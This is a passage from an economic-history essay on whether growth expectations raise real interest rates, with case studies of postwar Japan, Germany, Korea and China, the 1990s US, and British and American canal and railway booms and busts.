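It is also unclear how much growth expectations caused the changes in rates. When a country is recovering from a crisis, its growth forecast and real rate might both change for some other reason. The 2023 version of the paper describes a plan to test causation using news about valuable patents, which should raise expected growth without otherwise affecting interest rates, but that section was unfinished. The abstract of a later version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025), nonetheless claims that higher growth expectations "do indeed cause" higher long-term real rates.

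Chow and colleagues also compare real yields at the end of each year with growth over the next ten, fifteen and twenty years in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher yields came before faster growth, which would suggest that bond investors priced in their expectations and were roughly right, though the sample is effectively much smaller than the number of points on a chart. American inflation-linked yields in their data begin in 1999, so by 2022 only four starting years had a full twenty years of growth after them, and those periods overlapped almost entirely. Yields and growth also both drifted down after the 1990s, as population growth slowed and societies aged, and two falling trends will be correlated even if neither causes the other.

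### Why earlier studies found little

Several earlier studies found a weak or negative link between growth and real rates. Andrews and Farboodi attribute these results to the use of short-term rates, other measures of expected inflation, or both. James Hamilton and colleagues, for instance, joined American commercial paper rates and the Federal Reserve's policy rate into a series going back to the nineteenth century. Kurt Lunsford and Kenneth West studied American data from 1890 to 2016 and found that the age structure of the population explained the safe real rate better than growth did. Rates were lower when more people were between 40 and 64, the ages at which many households save most.

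Short-term rates also reflect central bank policy. In the early 1980s, for example, the Federal Reserve's campaign against inflation produced very high real rates and a recession at the same time, so in short-term data those years count as evidence against the Ramsey rule.

Lunsford and West also estimated expected inflation from past inflation, as did Claudio Borio and colleagues. If the estimate is noisy, measured real rates move for reasons unrelated to expectations, and any true link with growth becomes harder to detect.

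Rogoff and his co-authors found a negative correlation between growth and real rates using long-term loans, so the use of short-term rates cannot explain it. But their result is compatible with a positive effect of growth. If each extra point of growth raises real rates by 0.53 points, the two-point rise in growth since 1500–1800 raised them by about one point, while other forces lowered them by almost six. Those forces lowered rates by only about 0.17 points a decade, which can hide the effect of growth over centuries but should not hide the effect of a large change in expected growth over ten or twenty years.

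### Japan and West Germany after the war

Several countries have had growth accelerations much larger and faster than Britain's, but these can test the Ramsey rule only where lenders and borrowers were free to set interest rates and foreigners could not lend large amounts to the country. If foreigners can, a small economy that expects to grow will borrow abroad at the world interest rate, and its own rate will hardly move. After the Second World War, most governments restricted borrowing from abroad, but many of them also controlled domestic interest rates.

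Japan's output per head grew by about 8% a year between the mid-1950s and 1973. With impatience at 1%, the Ramsey rule predicts a real rate of about 5% if θ is 0.53 and 9% if θ is 1. But a 1947 law let the authorities cap the interest that banks paid. For most of the 1960s a one-year deposit earned about 5.5% while consumer prices rose by nearly 6% a year, so savers earned roughly nothing after inflation. The government issued almost no long-term bonds until 1966, and it then placed them with banks at yields below free-market levels.

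The rate at which Japanese banks lent to each other overnight was less tightly controlled. It averaged roughly 8% in the 1960s, or about 2% after consumer price inflation. Wholesale prices rose by little more than 1% a year, so for a manufacturer the same rate was nearly 7% in real terms. The overnight rate still depended heavily on the Bank of Japan, which told banks how much they could lend. Controls kept real rates on savings from rising before or during the boom.

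Besides controls, higher saving helped keep rates low. Japanese households saved about a tenth of their income in the mid-1950s and about a fifth by the early 1970s, whereas the simple theory predicts a fall. Borrowing to buy a home or a car was difficult, so families had to save first. People may also have been slow to get used to higher incomes. Chow and colleagues discuss models in which people value their consumption relative to that of others around them. In the most extreme of these, growth that makes everyone richer at the same rate gives nobody a reason to save less, so the real rate does not change.

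West Germany comes closer to a fair test. Its output grew by about 8% a year in the 1950s. The government at first capped bond yields and then gave tax breaks to buyers of certain bonds, but from the mid-1950s the bond market was much freer than Japan's. Long-term yields were then mostly 6% to 7% and inflation was about 2%, implying a real rate of 4% to 5%. This was high compared with the United States, where long-term government bonds yielded 3% to 4% before subtracting inflation.

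Expected growth is only one possible explanation for Germany's high real yields. The currency reform of 1948 had wiped out most of the value of savings held in the old currency, and Germans who had lost their savings twice in one generation had good reason to demand a high return. Real yields were high while growth was accelerating, but they stayed at about 4% when growth slowed to between 4% and 5% in the 1960s. The controls of the early 1950s make it impossible to tell whether yields would have risen before growth accelerated.

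### South Korea and China

South Korea's growth took off around 1963, at a time when the government set bank interest rates. In September 1965 it doubled the rate on one-year deposits from 15% to 30%. Inflation was falling, so savers earned a real return of well over 10%, and bank deposits grew very quickly. Real rates therefore rose as growth accelerated, but the government had chosen the deposit rate to attract savings into banks. It later lowered the rate, and in the mid-1970s high inflation made the real return negative while the economy was still growing fast.

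Interest rates were less controlled in the informal market, where firms borrowed from private lenders. Borrowers there paid roughly 50% to 60% a year through the second half of the 1960s. Inflation fell from nearly 30% in 1964 to about 11% later in the decade, so the real cost of these loans rose after growth had begun. Part of that cost compensated lenders for the risk of default and the legal risk of lending outside the banks. The legal risk materialized in August 1972, when the government ordered informal lenders to accept lower interest and later repayment.

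China had the largest acceleration, with output per head growing by about 8% a year between 1980 and 2010. The central bank fixed deposit and loan rates, and it did not remove the last formal ceiling on deposit rates until 2015. Inflation often exceeded the deposit rate, most severely in the late 1980s and the mid-1990s. Savers could not easily send money abroad, so they had few alternatives to deposits that earned roughly nothing after inflation.

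China's national saving rose to about half of GDP by the late 2000s, which would have pushed down interest rates even if the market had set them. As state firms stopped providing housing, pensions and medical care, families had to save for emergencies themselves. In some of the models Chow and colleagues review, such precautionary saving can offset some or all of the effect of expected growth on the real rate.

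### The United States, 1995–2004

The acceleration in American growth around the turn of the century was much smaller, but bond investors were free to respond to it, and part of their response can be seen in inflation-linked bonds. Output per hour in American businesses had grown by about 1.5% a year since the early 1970s. Between 1995 and 2004 it grew by almost 3% a year, as firms invested in computers and communications equipment and the industries that made them became much more productive.

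The Treasury first sold ten-year inflation-linked bonds in January 1997, at a real yield of about 3.4%. By January 2000 the yield was about 4.3%, and forecasters had raised their predictions of annual growth over the next ten years from about 2.5% to about 3%. If real yields rise by 0.53 percentage points for each additional point of expected growth, the higher forecasts would explain roughly a third of the rise in yields. If yields rise one for one with expected growth, they would explain a little more than half.

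Other factors were also pushing yields up. The Federal Reserve started raising short-term rates in June 1999. Inflation-linked bonds were new and harder to sell than ordinary ones, so investors wanted a higher yield to hold them. Subtracting forecast inflation from the yield on ordinary ten-year bonds gives a real rate of about 3.5% in both 1995 and 2000, with no lasting rise in between. On either measure, real rates did not rise before productivity accelerated. The inflation-linked yield rose two or three years into the acceleration, when evidence for it was already appearing in official statistics.

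Inflation-linked yields then fell to about 2% by 2003, although productivity was still growing quickly. The 2001 recession and the Federal Reserve's rate cuts explain part of the fall. Ben Bernanke, then a Federal Reserve governor, argued in 2005 that heavy saving in Asia and the oil-exporting countries was also lowering American rates. An interpretation more favorable to the markets is that investors foresaw the productivity slowdown that began around 2005.

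The growth that followed gives this interpretation little support. Investors required a real yield of about 4.3% on inflation-linked bonds at the start of 2000 and less than half that in 2003, but American GDP grew by roughly 1.7% a year in the ten years after 2000 and at about the same rate in the ten years after 2003.

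## Canal and railway shares in Britain

Canals were the first new technology of the industrial revolution in which the British public could buy shares. One horse could pull a barge carrying about 50 tons on a broad canal, but a wagon carrying little more than half a ton on a soft road. According to Satchell's *Navigable waterways and the economy of England and Wales*, moving coal more than fifteen miles by road made it too expensive to sell at a profit.

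The Duke of Bridgewater borrowed heavily to build a canal from his coal mines at Worsley to Manchester. The canal opened in the early 1760s. Narron and Skeie, in a history of the canal boom for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, report that the price of coal halved while the duke's profits soared. Other landowners and merchants copied him, but canals were expensive and each needed its own Act of Parliament, so promoters started only twenty-five in the next thirty years.

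Some of these early canals became extremely profitable. Parliament authorised the Loughborough Canal in 1776, and its owners put in £142.85 for each of its 70 shares. In 1824 each share paid a dividend of £200 and sold for as much as £5,000, according to Global Financial Data's *The Loughborough Canal and the Greatest 70 Shares in History*.

### The boom of the 1790s

Parliament approved one new canal in 1790, six in 1791, seven in 1792 and twenty-one in 1793. Investors in the Grand Junction Canal, which was to link London with the Midlands, had to attend a meeting in a church at Stony Stratford to subscribe for shares. In October 1792 the company's £100 shares rose to £472.75, six months before Parliament approved the canal. By 1795, with Britain at war with France and construction costs rising, the price had fallen to about £100.

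At a discount rate of 5%, £472.75 was a fair price only if investors expected a dividend of about £24 a year for ever, or 24% of the original £100. Some canals did earn that much, and the Loughborough eventually paid 140% of its original cost. But investors wrongly assumed that new canals would do as well as the old ones.

Geography made it unlikely that later canals would be as profitable as the early ones. Engineers needed roughly one lock for every seven feet that a canal climbed, and each lock was expensive to build and took a boat about thirteen minutes to pass. Promoters had good reason to build the easiest routes between coal and customers first, which left later promoters with harder routes or places with less traffic. The Kennet and Avon Canal, which Parliament authorised in 1794, needed a long flight of locks to climb one hill near Devizes. The builders of the Dorset and Somerset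 Canal, which also came out of the boom, gave up before finishing it. Some canals paid dividends for a century, while others never paid any.

Historians have struggled to calculate an average return from such examples because the companies' accounts are misleading. Arnold and McCartney (2011) estimated returns for a set of major English canals and found that the accounts left out some of the money shareholders had put in. If shareholders had put in £200 for each share recorded at £100, for example, a 20% dividend was a 10% return. The early canals' high dividends therefore overstate their owners' returns, though by far too little to account for the Loughborough's 140% dividend.

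Few buyers in 1824 priced in the risk that railways posed even to successful canals. The Loughborough's share price of £5,000 was 25 times its dividend, which made sense only if the income would last for decades. Much of that income came from coal travelling to Leicester. In 1832 the owners of nearby Leicestershire pits opened a railway to the town and undercut the Nottinghamshire coal that arrived by canal. The Nottinghamshire owners asked the canal companies for lower tolls, received only small concessions, and began planning their own railway.

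### How promoters created a railway

Britain had two railway manias. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) estimates that investment in the first, in the mid-1830s, was roughly 14% of a year's GDP, equivalent to about $2 trillion in the United States in 2010. Share prices then crashed and many lines cost far more than planned, but within a few years the new railways were earning their shareholders more than they could have got elsewhere. People who ignored the sceptics in 1836 had been right, and the memory of this did much to encourage the second mania ten years later.

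To start a railway, promoters published a prospectus, invited applications for shares and collected deposits. They hired an engineer to survey the route and had to submit the plans to the government by 30 November. In the next parliamentary session, usually between February and August, a committee heard arguments for the line and objections from landowners and rival companies. An Act of Parliament gave the company the power to force landowners to sell. Construction usually began about a year later and took several years, so investors in 1845 had to estimate what a line would earn in the 1850s.

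Private individuals provided nearly all the money for Britain's railways, so the amount invested is a good measure of what investors believed. Elsewhere, including in the United States, governments helped pay for railways.

| Year | Miles authorised by Parliament | Miles open |
|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 805 | 2,240 |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 2,536 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 3,142 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 3,945 |
| 1850 | 8 | 6,621 |

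Between 1844 and 1847 Parliament authorised about 9,400 miles of railway, four times the length of the existing network. At the usual price of about £35,000 a mile, building all of it would have cost roughly £330 million, or two-thirds of a year's GDP. By 1851 companies had opened about 4,650 more miles, half of what Parliament had approved.

Railway investment peaked at about £44 million in 1847, two years after share prices peaked. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, compares this with government spending of about £50 million. His figures imply that railway investment was between 7% and 9% of GDP. The railway construction workforce that year was about twice the size of the British army.

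### Part-paid shares

Investors could commit to financing so much construction because they paid only a small deposit on their shares and agreed to pay the rest in instalments, known as calls, when the company needed the money.

Suppose a railway company issues £20 shares and asks for a deposit of £2. An investor with £100 can take fifty shares and promise to pay £900 later. If buyers come to believe that a fully paid share will be worth £22, a share with £18 still to pay is worth £4, ignoring interest. The line's value has risen by 10% and the investor's £100 has become £200. If buyers instead believe that a fully paid share will be worth £19, the part-paid share is worth £1 and the investor has lost half the £100. At £17 nobody would want the shares even as a gift, because the new owner would have to pay £18 for a share worth £17.

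The calls could ruin an investor even if the share price did not fall. If the company asked for £3 a share, the owner of fifty shares had to pay £150. Someone who had planned to sell at a profit long before the first call might have been able to pay only by selling other shares, and thousands of people faced calls in the same few years.

*Deriving the railway mania* (Campbell 2013) compares partly paid railway shares to modern derivatives. It argues that they magnified investors' gains and allowed many schemes to be financed at once, but later pushed prices down when companies called for the remaining payments. This helps explain why the boom in new companies was so large. It explains less well why investors valued the finished railways so highly.

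### The rise and fall of prices

The best-known index of railway share prices rose by well over half between 1843 and the summer of 1845, when it reached 167.9. It then fell 64%, to 60.5 at the end of 1849. The index covers a small number of established railways, so it leaves out most of the new companies whose shares had the greatest leverage. Leverage could have affected the established railways indirectly, because investors sold shares in them to pay calls on new shares.

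The established companies' own expansion also hurt them. When rivals proposed a competing line, an older company often promoted one itself or bought the rival. This could be the best decision for each company and still reduce the profits of all of them. Estimates of the fall in revenue per mile between the mid-1840s and the early 1850s range from about 15% to 40%, while the cost of building a mile hardly changed.

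Charlotte Brontë wrote in 1849 that her shares in the York and North Midland Railway had originally cost £50, had once reached £120, had paid a 10% dividend for some years, and were now worth £20. Charles Darwin did better with the London and North Western, whose shares had fallen about 55% from their peak.

By Brontë's figures, a £50 share paid a 10% dividend, or £5 a year, which was a yield of 4.2% at the peak price of £120. Consols yielded about 3%. A buyer satisfied with 4.2% needed the dividend only to last, while one who wanted 6% needed it to grow by 1.8% a year. Both expectations were plausible for a company that had been paying 10% for years. But the dividend didn't last, and some of it may never have been earned, since the company's chairman, George Hudson, was notorious for creative accounting.

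### Odlyzko's case against investors

Odlyzko argues that simple arithmetic could have shown investors that railways as a whole would disappoint them. Britain's railways had revenues of about £6 million in 1845, a little over 1% of GDP. Enthusiasts expected a network of 20,000 to 30,000 miles by about 1850. Odlyzko calculates that this network would have needed revenues of about £60 million to produce the profits they hoped for. That was more than 10% of GDP and as much as the government collected in taxes. Actual revenues in 1852 were £15 million.

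Odlyzko inferred the £60 million by assuming that investors expected most of the proposed lines to be built. Investors who expected Parliament to reject many of them, or companies to abandon them, would have needed less revenue. But a more cautious calculation, which counts only the lines already open in 1844 and those that Parliament authorised in the next four sessions, supports the same conclusion. Those lines total about 11,600 miles. If building cost £35,000 a mile and running the trains took two-fifths of revenue, a return of 5% required revenue of about £34 million, and a return of 10% required about £68 million. Even the smaller sum was more than twice what railways earned in 1852.

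The same assumptions imply that the network open in the early 1850s returned about 3.7% on its cost, only slightly more than investors could have earned on consols without the risk.

Promoters forecast revenue by hiring "traffic takers" to count the people and goods already moving by road and canal along the proposed route, then estimating how much a railway would carry. Odlyzko compared the 1836 forecasts for six prominent railways with their results in 1843 and found the forecasts remarkably accurate. The method failed badly in the 1840s because it ignored competition between railways, which had mattered little when there were few of them. Two companies planning lines to the same towns could both count the same passengers.

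Investors also received many warnings. *The Times* and *The Economist* both opposed the boom, and one railway newspaper mocked a company's subscribers by suggesting it build them a branch line to Bedlam, the London lunatic asylum. Most critics worried about whether the country could afford the construction. Only a few, including the politician James Morrison and the science writer Dionysius Lardner, asked whether the railways would have enough customers. Critics had made similar complaints in the 1830s, and investors who ignored them then had done well.

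Odlyzko notes that railway revenue had grown roughly tenfold after the first mania. But railways had then started from almost nothing, whereas by 1845 they were already a significant part of the economy.

### Campbell and Turner's defence

Campbell and Turner, in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, used extensive investor records to test the popular belief that amateurs caused the boom. They found very few investors they considered naive. Railway insiders invested large amounts of their own money and did no better than other experienced investors, which is strong evidence against the theory that insiders knowingly sold worthless shares to the public.

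Odlyzko, by contrast, describes most of the investors as new to the share market. The two descriptions are partly compatible, since a wealthy and well-informed merchant could be buying his first shares. Records of who held or subscribed for shares may also miss people who bought and sold quickly. Even if Campbell and Turner are entirely right about who the investors were, Odlyzko could still be right that they shared a mistake, since experienced people can do that too. The insiders' losses fit his argument well.

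The stronger defence is that railway shares were consistently priced, as Campbell (2012) found in *Myopic rationality in a Mania* after allowing for short-term dividend growth. He found that investors priced in short-term changes in dividends but could not predict longer-term ones. On this view, share prices rose because dividends were about to rise, and fell as dividends fell.

How much this excuses investors depends on how much of a share's value lies in the short term. At a discount rate of 4.2%, the first five years of a constant dividend account for less than a fifth of the price. Investors who forecast those years perfectly but knew nothing about later ones were guessing at more than four-fifths of the share's value, so short-sightedness was more than a minor flaw in a railway investor.

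Campbell and Turner (2010), in *'The Greatest Bubble in History'*, also tested Pástor and Veronesi's proposal that investors demand a higher return on shares (a higher discount rate) as a new technology becomes likely to spread through the whole economy, because its risks then affect everyone. On this account, prices can rise and crash without anyone making a mistake. Campbell and Turner built a daily index of share prices from 1843 to 1850 and found little evidence for this explanation.

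The two sides therefore agree that investors misjudged the long-run profits of railways, but disagree about whether they should have known better. The evidence favours Campbell and Turner on who made the mistake and on whether peak prices were sensible relative to the dividends of the time. It favours Odlyzko on whether the mistake was avoidable, because the figures for total revenue, construction costs and miles authorised were public and the calculation was not difficult. Investors lacked a reason to do it, since forecasting one line at a time had worked so well before.

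### What Victorian shareholders earned

The railways that survived the mania became the largest companies in the country. *How Good Was The Profitability Of British Railways, 1870-1912?* (Mitchell, Chambers and Crafts, 2009) studied fifteen of them. Their yearly profits averaged 5.6% of the cost of building and equipping the lines in the early 1870s and about 4.5% in the early 1900s. The paper estimates that companies needed about 5.75% to give investors a normal return for the risk. After the mid-1870s, only the Taff Vale, a small railway in the South Wales coalfield, reached that rate.

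An earlier study of railways by Arnold and McCartney found a steeper fall in the return on capital, from 4.8% in 1872 to 3.5% in 1912. Mitchell and his co-authors think the study counted capital that investors never paid in. In 1897–98, for example, the Midland Railway exchanged its old shares and bonds for new ones with a higher face value. Its recorded capital rose from £100 million to £168 million, although investors had contributed less than £5 million of new money. Dividing the same profits by the larger figure makes a modest decline in returns look much steeper.

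Ordinary shares nonetheless returned 6.7% a year after inflation from 1870 to 1897, including dividends and price changes, compared with about 4% for consols. Part of this return came from buyers paying more for the same income. The average dividend yield fell from 3.7% in 1877 to 2.8% in 1897, which by itself would raise the price of a share with an unchanged dividend by about a third.

From 1898 to 1913 railway shares returned little or nothing after inflation. Costs were rising, and an Act of 1894 had effectively stopped companies from raising their freight charges. A general rise in interest rates explains some of the loss, since consols also lost 0.5% a year. But foreign railway bonds returned about 5% a year, so investors had paid too much for British railways in particular. They had bid up the shares in the 1890s, after two decades of falling profitability, and in 1901 *The Economist*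 still doubted that the railways' prosperity was over.

### What the railways gave the economy

Passengers and firms gained far more than shareholders did. Mitchell and colleagues estimated how much more it would have cost to move people and goods without railways. They included the value of travellers' time and allowed for journeys people would not have made at the higher price. Passengers saved the equivalent of 3.0% of GDP in 1870 and 6.1% in 1912. Savings on freight were about 2.6% of GDP in 1865 and 6.4% in 1912.

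Adding these savings to the companies' profits gives an annual social return on capital of 23% in 1870, 28% in 1890 and 35% in 1912. Less than five percentage points of the 1912 return went to the companies' shareholders and bondholders. These returns may be somewhat too high, because savings from the whole network appear to have been divided by the capital of only fifteen companies, which made up about three-quarters of the industry. Even with a quarter of the savings removed, users would have gained several times as much as investors.

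A better-planned railway network might have provided the same benefits for less money. The economist Mark Casson designed a smaller hypothetical one, and Odlyzko (2016) discusses estimates that the real system wasted around 15% of a year's GDP. But Odlyzko argues that central planners in the 1840s would probably have done worse, because almost everyone at the time misunderstood what railways would mainly carry and where.

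### Timing, growth and the choice of companies

The enthusiasts of 1845 were right about how important railways would be. Britain had about 24,000 miles of line by the early 1920s, within the range they had imagined. Railway revenue reached £109 million in 1905, or 6% of GDP, well above the £60 million that Odlyzko says the enthusiasts hoped for. In 1845 a satirist mocked promoters with a story about a railway through an empty Highland valley, and by 1894 the valley thought to have inspired him had two railways.

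Investors who bought railway shares in 1845 were wrong largely about timing, and the mistake cost them a great deal. Railways took about sixty years to earn the share of national income that would have satisfied these investors, but the price of a share in 1845 depended mostly on what railways would earn over the next few decades. At a discount rate of 5%, a pound received in 1905 was worth about 7p in 1850.

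Share prices are weak evidence of how much investors expected railways to raise growth, and there is no sign in consol yields that anybody expected a large increase. Consols yielded about 3% in 1845, slightly less than in the late 1830s. If savings to users are counted as extra national income, railways added about 5.6% to it between 1830 and 1870, or 0.14 percentage points a year. Under the Ramsey rule with θ at 1, perfect foresight of that extra growth would have raised the real interest rate by only about the same amount. A railway boom that absorbed 7% to 9% of GDP in a single year could therefore happen with almost no change in consol yields.

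Investors also struggled to identify the best companies. The insiders whom Campbell and Turner studied knew the industry as well as anyone but did no better than other experienced investors. Companies later performed very differently. From 1870 to 1913, the Taff Vale consistently paid good dividends, while the London, Chatham and Dover, which served some of the richest parts of the country, paid its ordinary shareholders nothing.

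## Canals and railroads in the United States

Unlike the British, Americans built canals and railroads mostly with borrowed money. State governments did much of the early borrowing, and railroad companies later relied mainly on debt (Schiffman 2001, *Political-Legal Institutions and the Railroad Financing Mix, 1885-1929*). Bond prices and defaults are therefore the best record of what investors expected.

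Bond prices reveal less than share prices about how successful investors expected a canal or railroad to be. If a state borrows $100 at 6% to build a canal, the lender receives $6 a year whether the canal earns $6 or $60. Bond yields therefore mainly reflect the chance that the borrower will stop paying.

### The Erie Canal and its imitators

New York began the Erie Canal in 1817 and finished it in 1825, linking the Hudson River to Lake Erie. The state was unsure how much the tolls would bring in, so it set aside a salt tax and duties on auctions to pay the interest on its canal debt. *Sovereign Debt and Repudiation* (Wallis, Sylla and Grinath, 2004) reports that by 1824 these taxes raised $290,000 towards an interest bill of $350,000, and tolls on the unfinished canal were already higher than expected. By 1841 New York had repaid all but $1.25 million of the original $7 million debt.

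Other states followed New York in building canals but were less cautious. State debts grew from $81 million in 1835 to $198 million in 1841, and foreigners, mostly British, held about half. A third of the money went into banks, and most of the rest into canals and railroads. Pennsylvania began its network in 1826 without raising taxes, and borrowed more to pay the interest on its earlier loans. In 1835, when the main line opened, tolls brought in $684,000 and interest cost $1.17 million.

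Indiana, a frontier state with a few hundred thousand people, authorised $10 million of borrowing in 1836. Its officials forecast that in 1842 canal tolls would cover only $120,000 of a $420,000 interest bill, and that land taxes would cover much of the rest, because they assumed property values would grow by 10% a year. But the average value of taxable land fell from $8.23 an acre in 1837 to $3.73 in 1842. Property taxes raised $393,000 that year, while the interest came to $500,000. Wallis and his co-authors calculate that if land had stayed at about $7 an acre, Indiana could have paid the interest.

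Lenders also relied on land values, which themselves reflected forecasts. Farmland near a planned canal was worth more if buyers expected the canal to be built and settlers to follow.

Between 1841 and 1843 eight states and the territory of Florida defaulted. New York avoided default by halting canal work and bringing back its property tax. English (1996), in *Understanding the Costs of Sovereign Default*, found that most of the defaulting states eventually repaid in full, although foreign creditors had no way to force them.

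The table shows average yields on state bonds in London, from Kim and Wallis (2005), in *The market for American state government bonds*.

| Period | New York (%) | Ohio (%) | Pennsylvania (%) | Indiana (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1834 | 2.90 | 3.55 | 3.89 | 4.27 |
| Early 1839 | 4.96 | 5.22 | 4.96 | 5.92 |
| Late 1840 | 5.70 | 6.12 | 6.03 | 8.22 |
| Early 1842 | 6.62 | 8.86 | 14.87 | 26.00 |
| Late 1843 | 4.86 | 6.61 | 10.91 | 24.80 |

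By 1834 investors were demanding higher yields from Pennsylvania and Indiana, which later defaulted, than from New York and Ohio, which did not. But they badly underestimated the danger. In early 1839 Indiana paid about one percentage point more than New York, enough to cover only a 2% yearly chance of losing half the loan, and it defaulted within two years. A single default could be bad luck, but several at once suggest that lenders had missed a risk the western and southern states shared, a fall in land prices.

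Pennsylvania's low yield in 1839 was also partly due to a single buyer, the Bank of the United States of Pennsylvania, which had agreed to buy large amounts of the state's debt in return for a state charter. From late 1837 to April 1839 the yield in Philadelphia hardly moved from 4.5%. The bank failed in February 1841. Finance History and Policy's *Debt Ceiling Dilemma* (2011), a post by one of the compilers of the price data, notes that Pennsylvania's bonds fell from the low 90s to the low 70s in six weeks early that year. The state did not default until August 1842, so investors had marked down its bonds more than a year in advance.

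### How the railroads raised money

Many states restricted their borrowing after the defaults, and companies raised most of the money for the railroads that followed. The federal government helped by giving the companies about 130 million acres of public land between 1850 and 1871. The Union Pacific and Central Pacific, which together built the first line to the Pacific, received up to twenty square miles for each mile of track, as well as loans of government bonds. The Northern Pacific received more land but no loans. Railroads sold land to settlers and pledged it as security to bondholders, many of them European, so the bondholders' investment also depended on the price of land.

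The people who controlled a railroad often owned the company that built it, and they kept some of the borrowed money for themselves by having the railroad overpay that company. The best-known example is Crédit Mobilier, the company through which insiders built much of the Union Pacific.

Suppose a mile of line costs $30,000 to build, but the railroad pays a company owned by its insiders $50,000 in bonds to build it. At 6% interest, the railroad owes $3,000 a year instead of the $1,800 it would owe under an honest contract. If the line earns $2,400 a year, the railroad defaults, even though the line earns 8% on what it cost to build. A default can therefore mean that lenders trusted the wrong people, even if the railroad was worth building.

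### The panic of 1873

Jay Cooke's bank was famous for selling government bonds to the public during the Civil War. In 1869 it took on the financing of the Northern Pacific, a railroad planned to run from Lake Superior to the Pacific coast through country with few settlers. Cooke offered 7.3% interest, well above the yield on government bonds, but could not sell enough bonds. The bank collapsed on 18 September 1873. Financial History (2023) reports that share prices fell 25%, the New York Stock Exchange closed for ten days, and railroads attracted little new investment until 1879.

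Liaquat Ahamed's *1873* (2026) places that year's crisis in a worldwide boom, which he has compared with today's spending on AI. According to Kirkus Reviews' *1873* (2026), he thinks bubbles are not especially hard to spot. Prices on the Vienna stock exchange fell 45% on a single day in May 1873, according to a review of the book excerpted in The Dangerous Economist's *'1873' Review* (2026). But Vienna's boom had begun in housing, so its crash is weak evidence about what buyers of American railroad bonds believed.

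Mixon (2008), in *The Crisis of 1873*, studied the prices of American securities, including share options. An option to sell a share at a fixed price insures against a fall, so its price shows how worried investors are. Before the crash, insurance against large falls became more expensive, mainly for railroads with heavy debts, and bond and share prices reflected the same concern. Mixon concludes that investors were watching the risks and were not caught up in an irrational mania.

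His evidence shows that investors knew which railroads were risky, but it is weaker on whether they charged enough for the risk. Stanford GSB (2011) describes a study by Ilya Strebulaev and three colleagues covering 150 years of American corporate bonds. Defaults amounted to 36% of the market's total value in 1873–75 and more than half in 1871–79. The study also found that the extra yield on corporate bonds did not help predict when waves of default would come.

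The railroads' own success made their debts harder to pay. Cheaper transport and mechanised factories helped push consumer prices down by about 1.6% a year between 1873 and 1896, so a railroad paying 7% on its bonds was paying about 8.6% in real terms. Freight charges per ton-mile roughly halved between 1870 and 1890, so the railroads needed much more traffic to keep their revenue steady.

### The receiverships

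A railroad that could not pay its debts usually went into receivership, in which a court appointed a manager to keep the trains running while creditors negotiated. Between 1876 and 1880, creditors forced the sale of about 20,000 miles of line, roughly a fifth of the network. In *Off the Rails*, Cotter (2021) found that the defaults after 1873 reduced lending by local banks, partly because receivers lacked the legal powers to keep the lines fully running.

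The panic of 1893 brought another wave of railroad failures. That December, railroads in receivership accounted for 24% of the country's railroad mileage, 21% of share capital and 20% of bonded debt, according to Bradstreet's, a business newspaper. The failed lines therefore had about a sixth less debt per mile than the average railroad, so too little traffic probably caused many of the failures.

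The Northern Pacific went into receivership in 1875, and its bondholders had to exchange their bonds for preferred shares, which pay dividends only when the company can afford them. The line reached the Pacific in 1883 and went into receivership again in 1893.

### Building ahead of demand

Historians disagree about whether Americans built railroads before there were enough customers. Albert Fishlow tested this for the Midwest in the 1850s by checking whether new lines lost money until more people settled nearby. He found that most earned reasonable profits from early on, because they ran through areas that farmers had already settled. Some of those farmers had moved there because they expected a railroad, so the early profits depended partly on the settlers' foresight.

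White (2011) argues in *Railroaded* that the later transcontinental lines were political, business and social failures that nobody should have built when and where they did. The Northern Pacific's two failures support him. The evidence on the Union Pacific is mixed. Robert Fogel estimated in 1960 that it earned about 12% a year on its construction cost in the 1870s, and that the return to the country as a whole was about 30%. Investors had been so doubtful about the line that its promoters could not finance it without government help. If Fogel is right, those investors were too pessimistic. But the railroad went into receivership in 1893, so whether investors misjudged it depends heavily on the years chosen and on how much debt the company carried.

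### What investors earned

Bondholders did badly in the 1870s. If about 6% of bonds defaulted each year and holders recovered half their money, a bond yielding 7% returned about 4%, less than government bonds paid at the start of the decade. Falling prices raised the real return on both. Investors who held many bonds over a much longer period did better. Strebulaev and his colleagues found that, over the long run, the extra yield on corporate bonds was about twice the losses from default.

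According to the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, about 64% of railroad shares by value paid no dividend in 1890, and about 70% paid none in 1895. These figures overstate shareholders' losses, because companies often gave shares to people who bought their bonds, for little or no money.

### Three estimates of the gain to the country

In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), Fogel used the social saving method, which Mitchell and colleagues later applied to British railways. He compared the cost of shipping 1890's farm goods by rail with the cost of shipping them by canal, river and wagon. Water rates were often lower than rail rates, so much of the saving came from avoiding other costs, such as longer wagon trips to the water and the extra stocks needed when canals froze. He estimated the total saving at about 2.7% of national income. Fogel regarded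 such estimates as an upper limit, because without railroads people would have shipped less or farmed elsewhere. Critics such as Paul David replied that canals might have become crowded and expensive if they had carried all that traffic.

Donaldson and Hornbeck (2013), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, used farmland prices to estimate the economic effect of railroads. They calculated the cheapest route from each county to every other county and combined the results into a measure of "market access", which is high when a county can reach many customers cheaply. They then compared changes in market access with changes in land values between 1870 and 1890. Where access rose by 1%, land values rose by about 1.1%. From this they estimated that removing all railroads in 1890 would have cut the value of American farmland by 64%, and that extra canals would have made up only 13% of the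 loss. The published version, Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), put the fall at 60%. At the mortgage rates of the time, a 60% fall is equivalent to losing about 3.2% of national income every year.

This method captures effects that a comparison of freight bills misses, such as a county's gain when a new line elsewhere gives it a shorter route. But both estimates cover agriculture and assume that farms and firms were already using labour and materials about as well as they could.

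Hornbeck and Rotemberg, in *Railroads, Market Integration, and Aggregate Productivity Growth*, estimate how much the country gained when railroads helped factories expand. Suppose a factory can turn another $100 of labour and materials into goods worth $130, but does not expand because it has too few customers or cannot borrow. If a railroad brings it customers and it expands, the country gains $30 on top of any saving on freight. Adding up such gains, they estimate that American productivity in 1890 would have been 25% lower without railroads, a loss the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago puts at about $3 billion a year. If part of the $30 covers the cost of buildings and machines, the gain is smaller.

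### What bond prices foresaw

Americans understood that canals and railroads mattered. The railroad network grew from about 30,000 miles in 1860 to more than 160,000 in 1890, and investors kept investing after each wave of defaults. Bond prices add little evidence of this, because bondholders did not share in a railroad's success.

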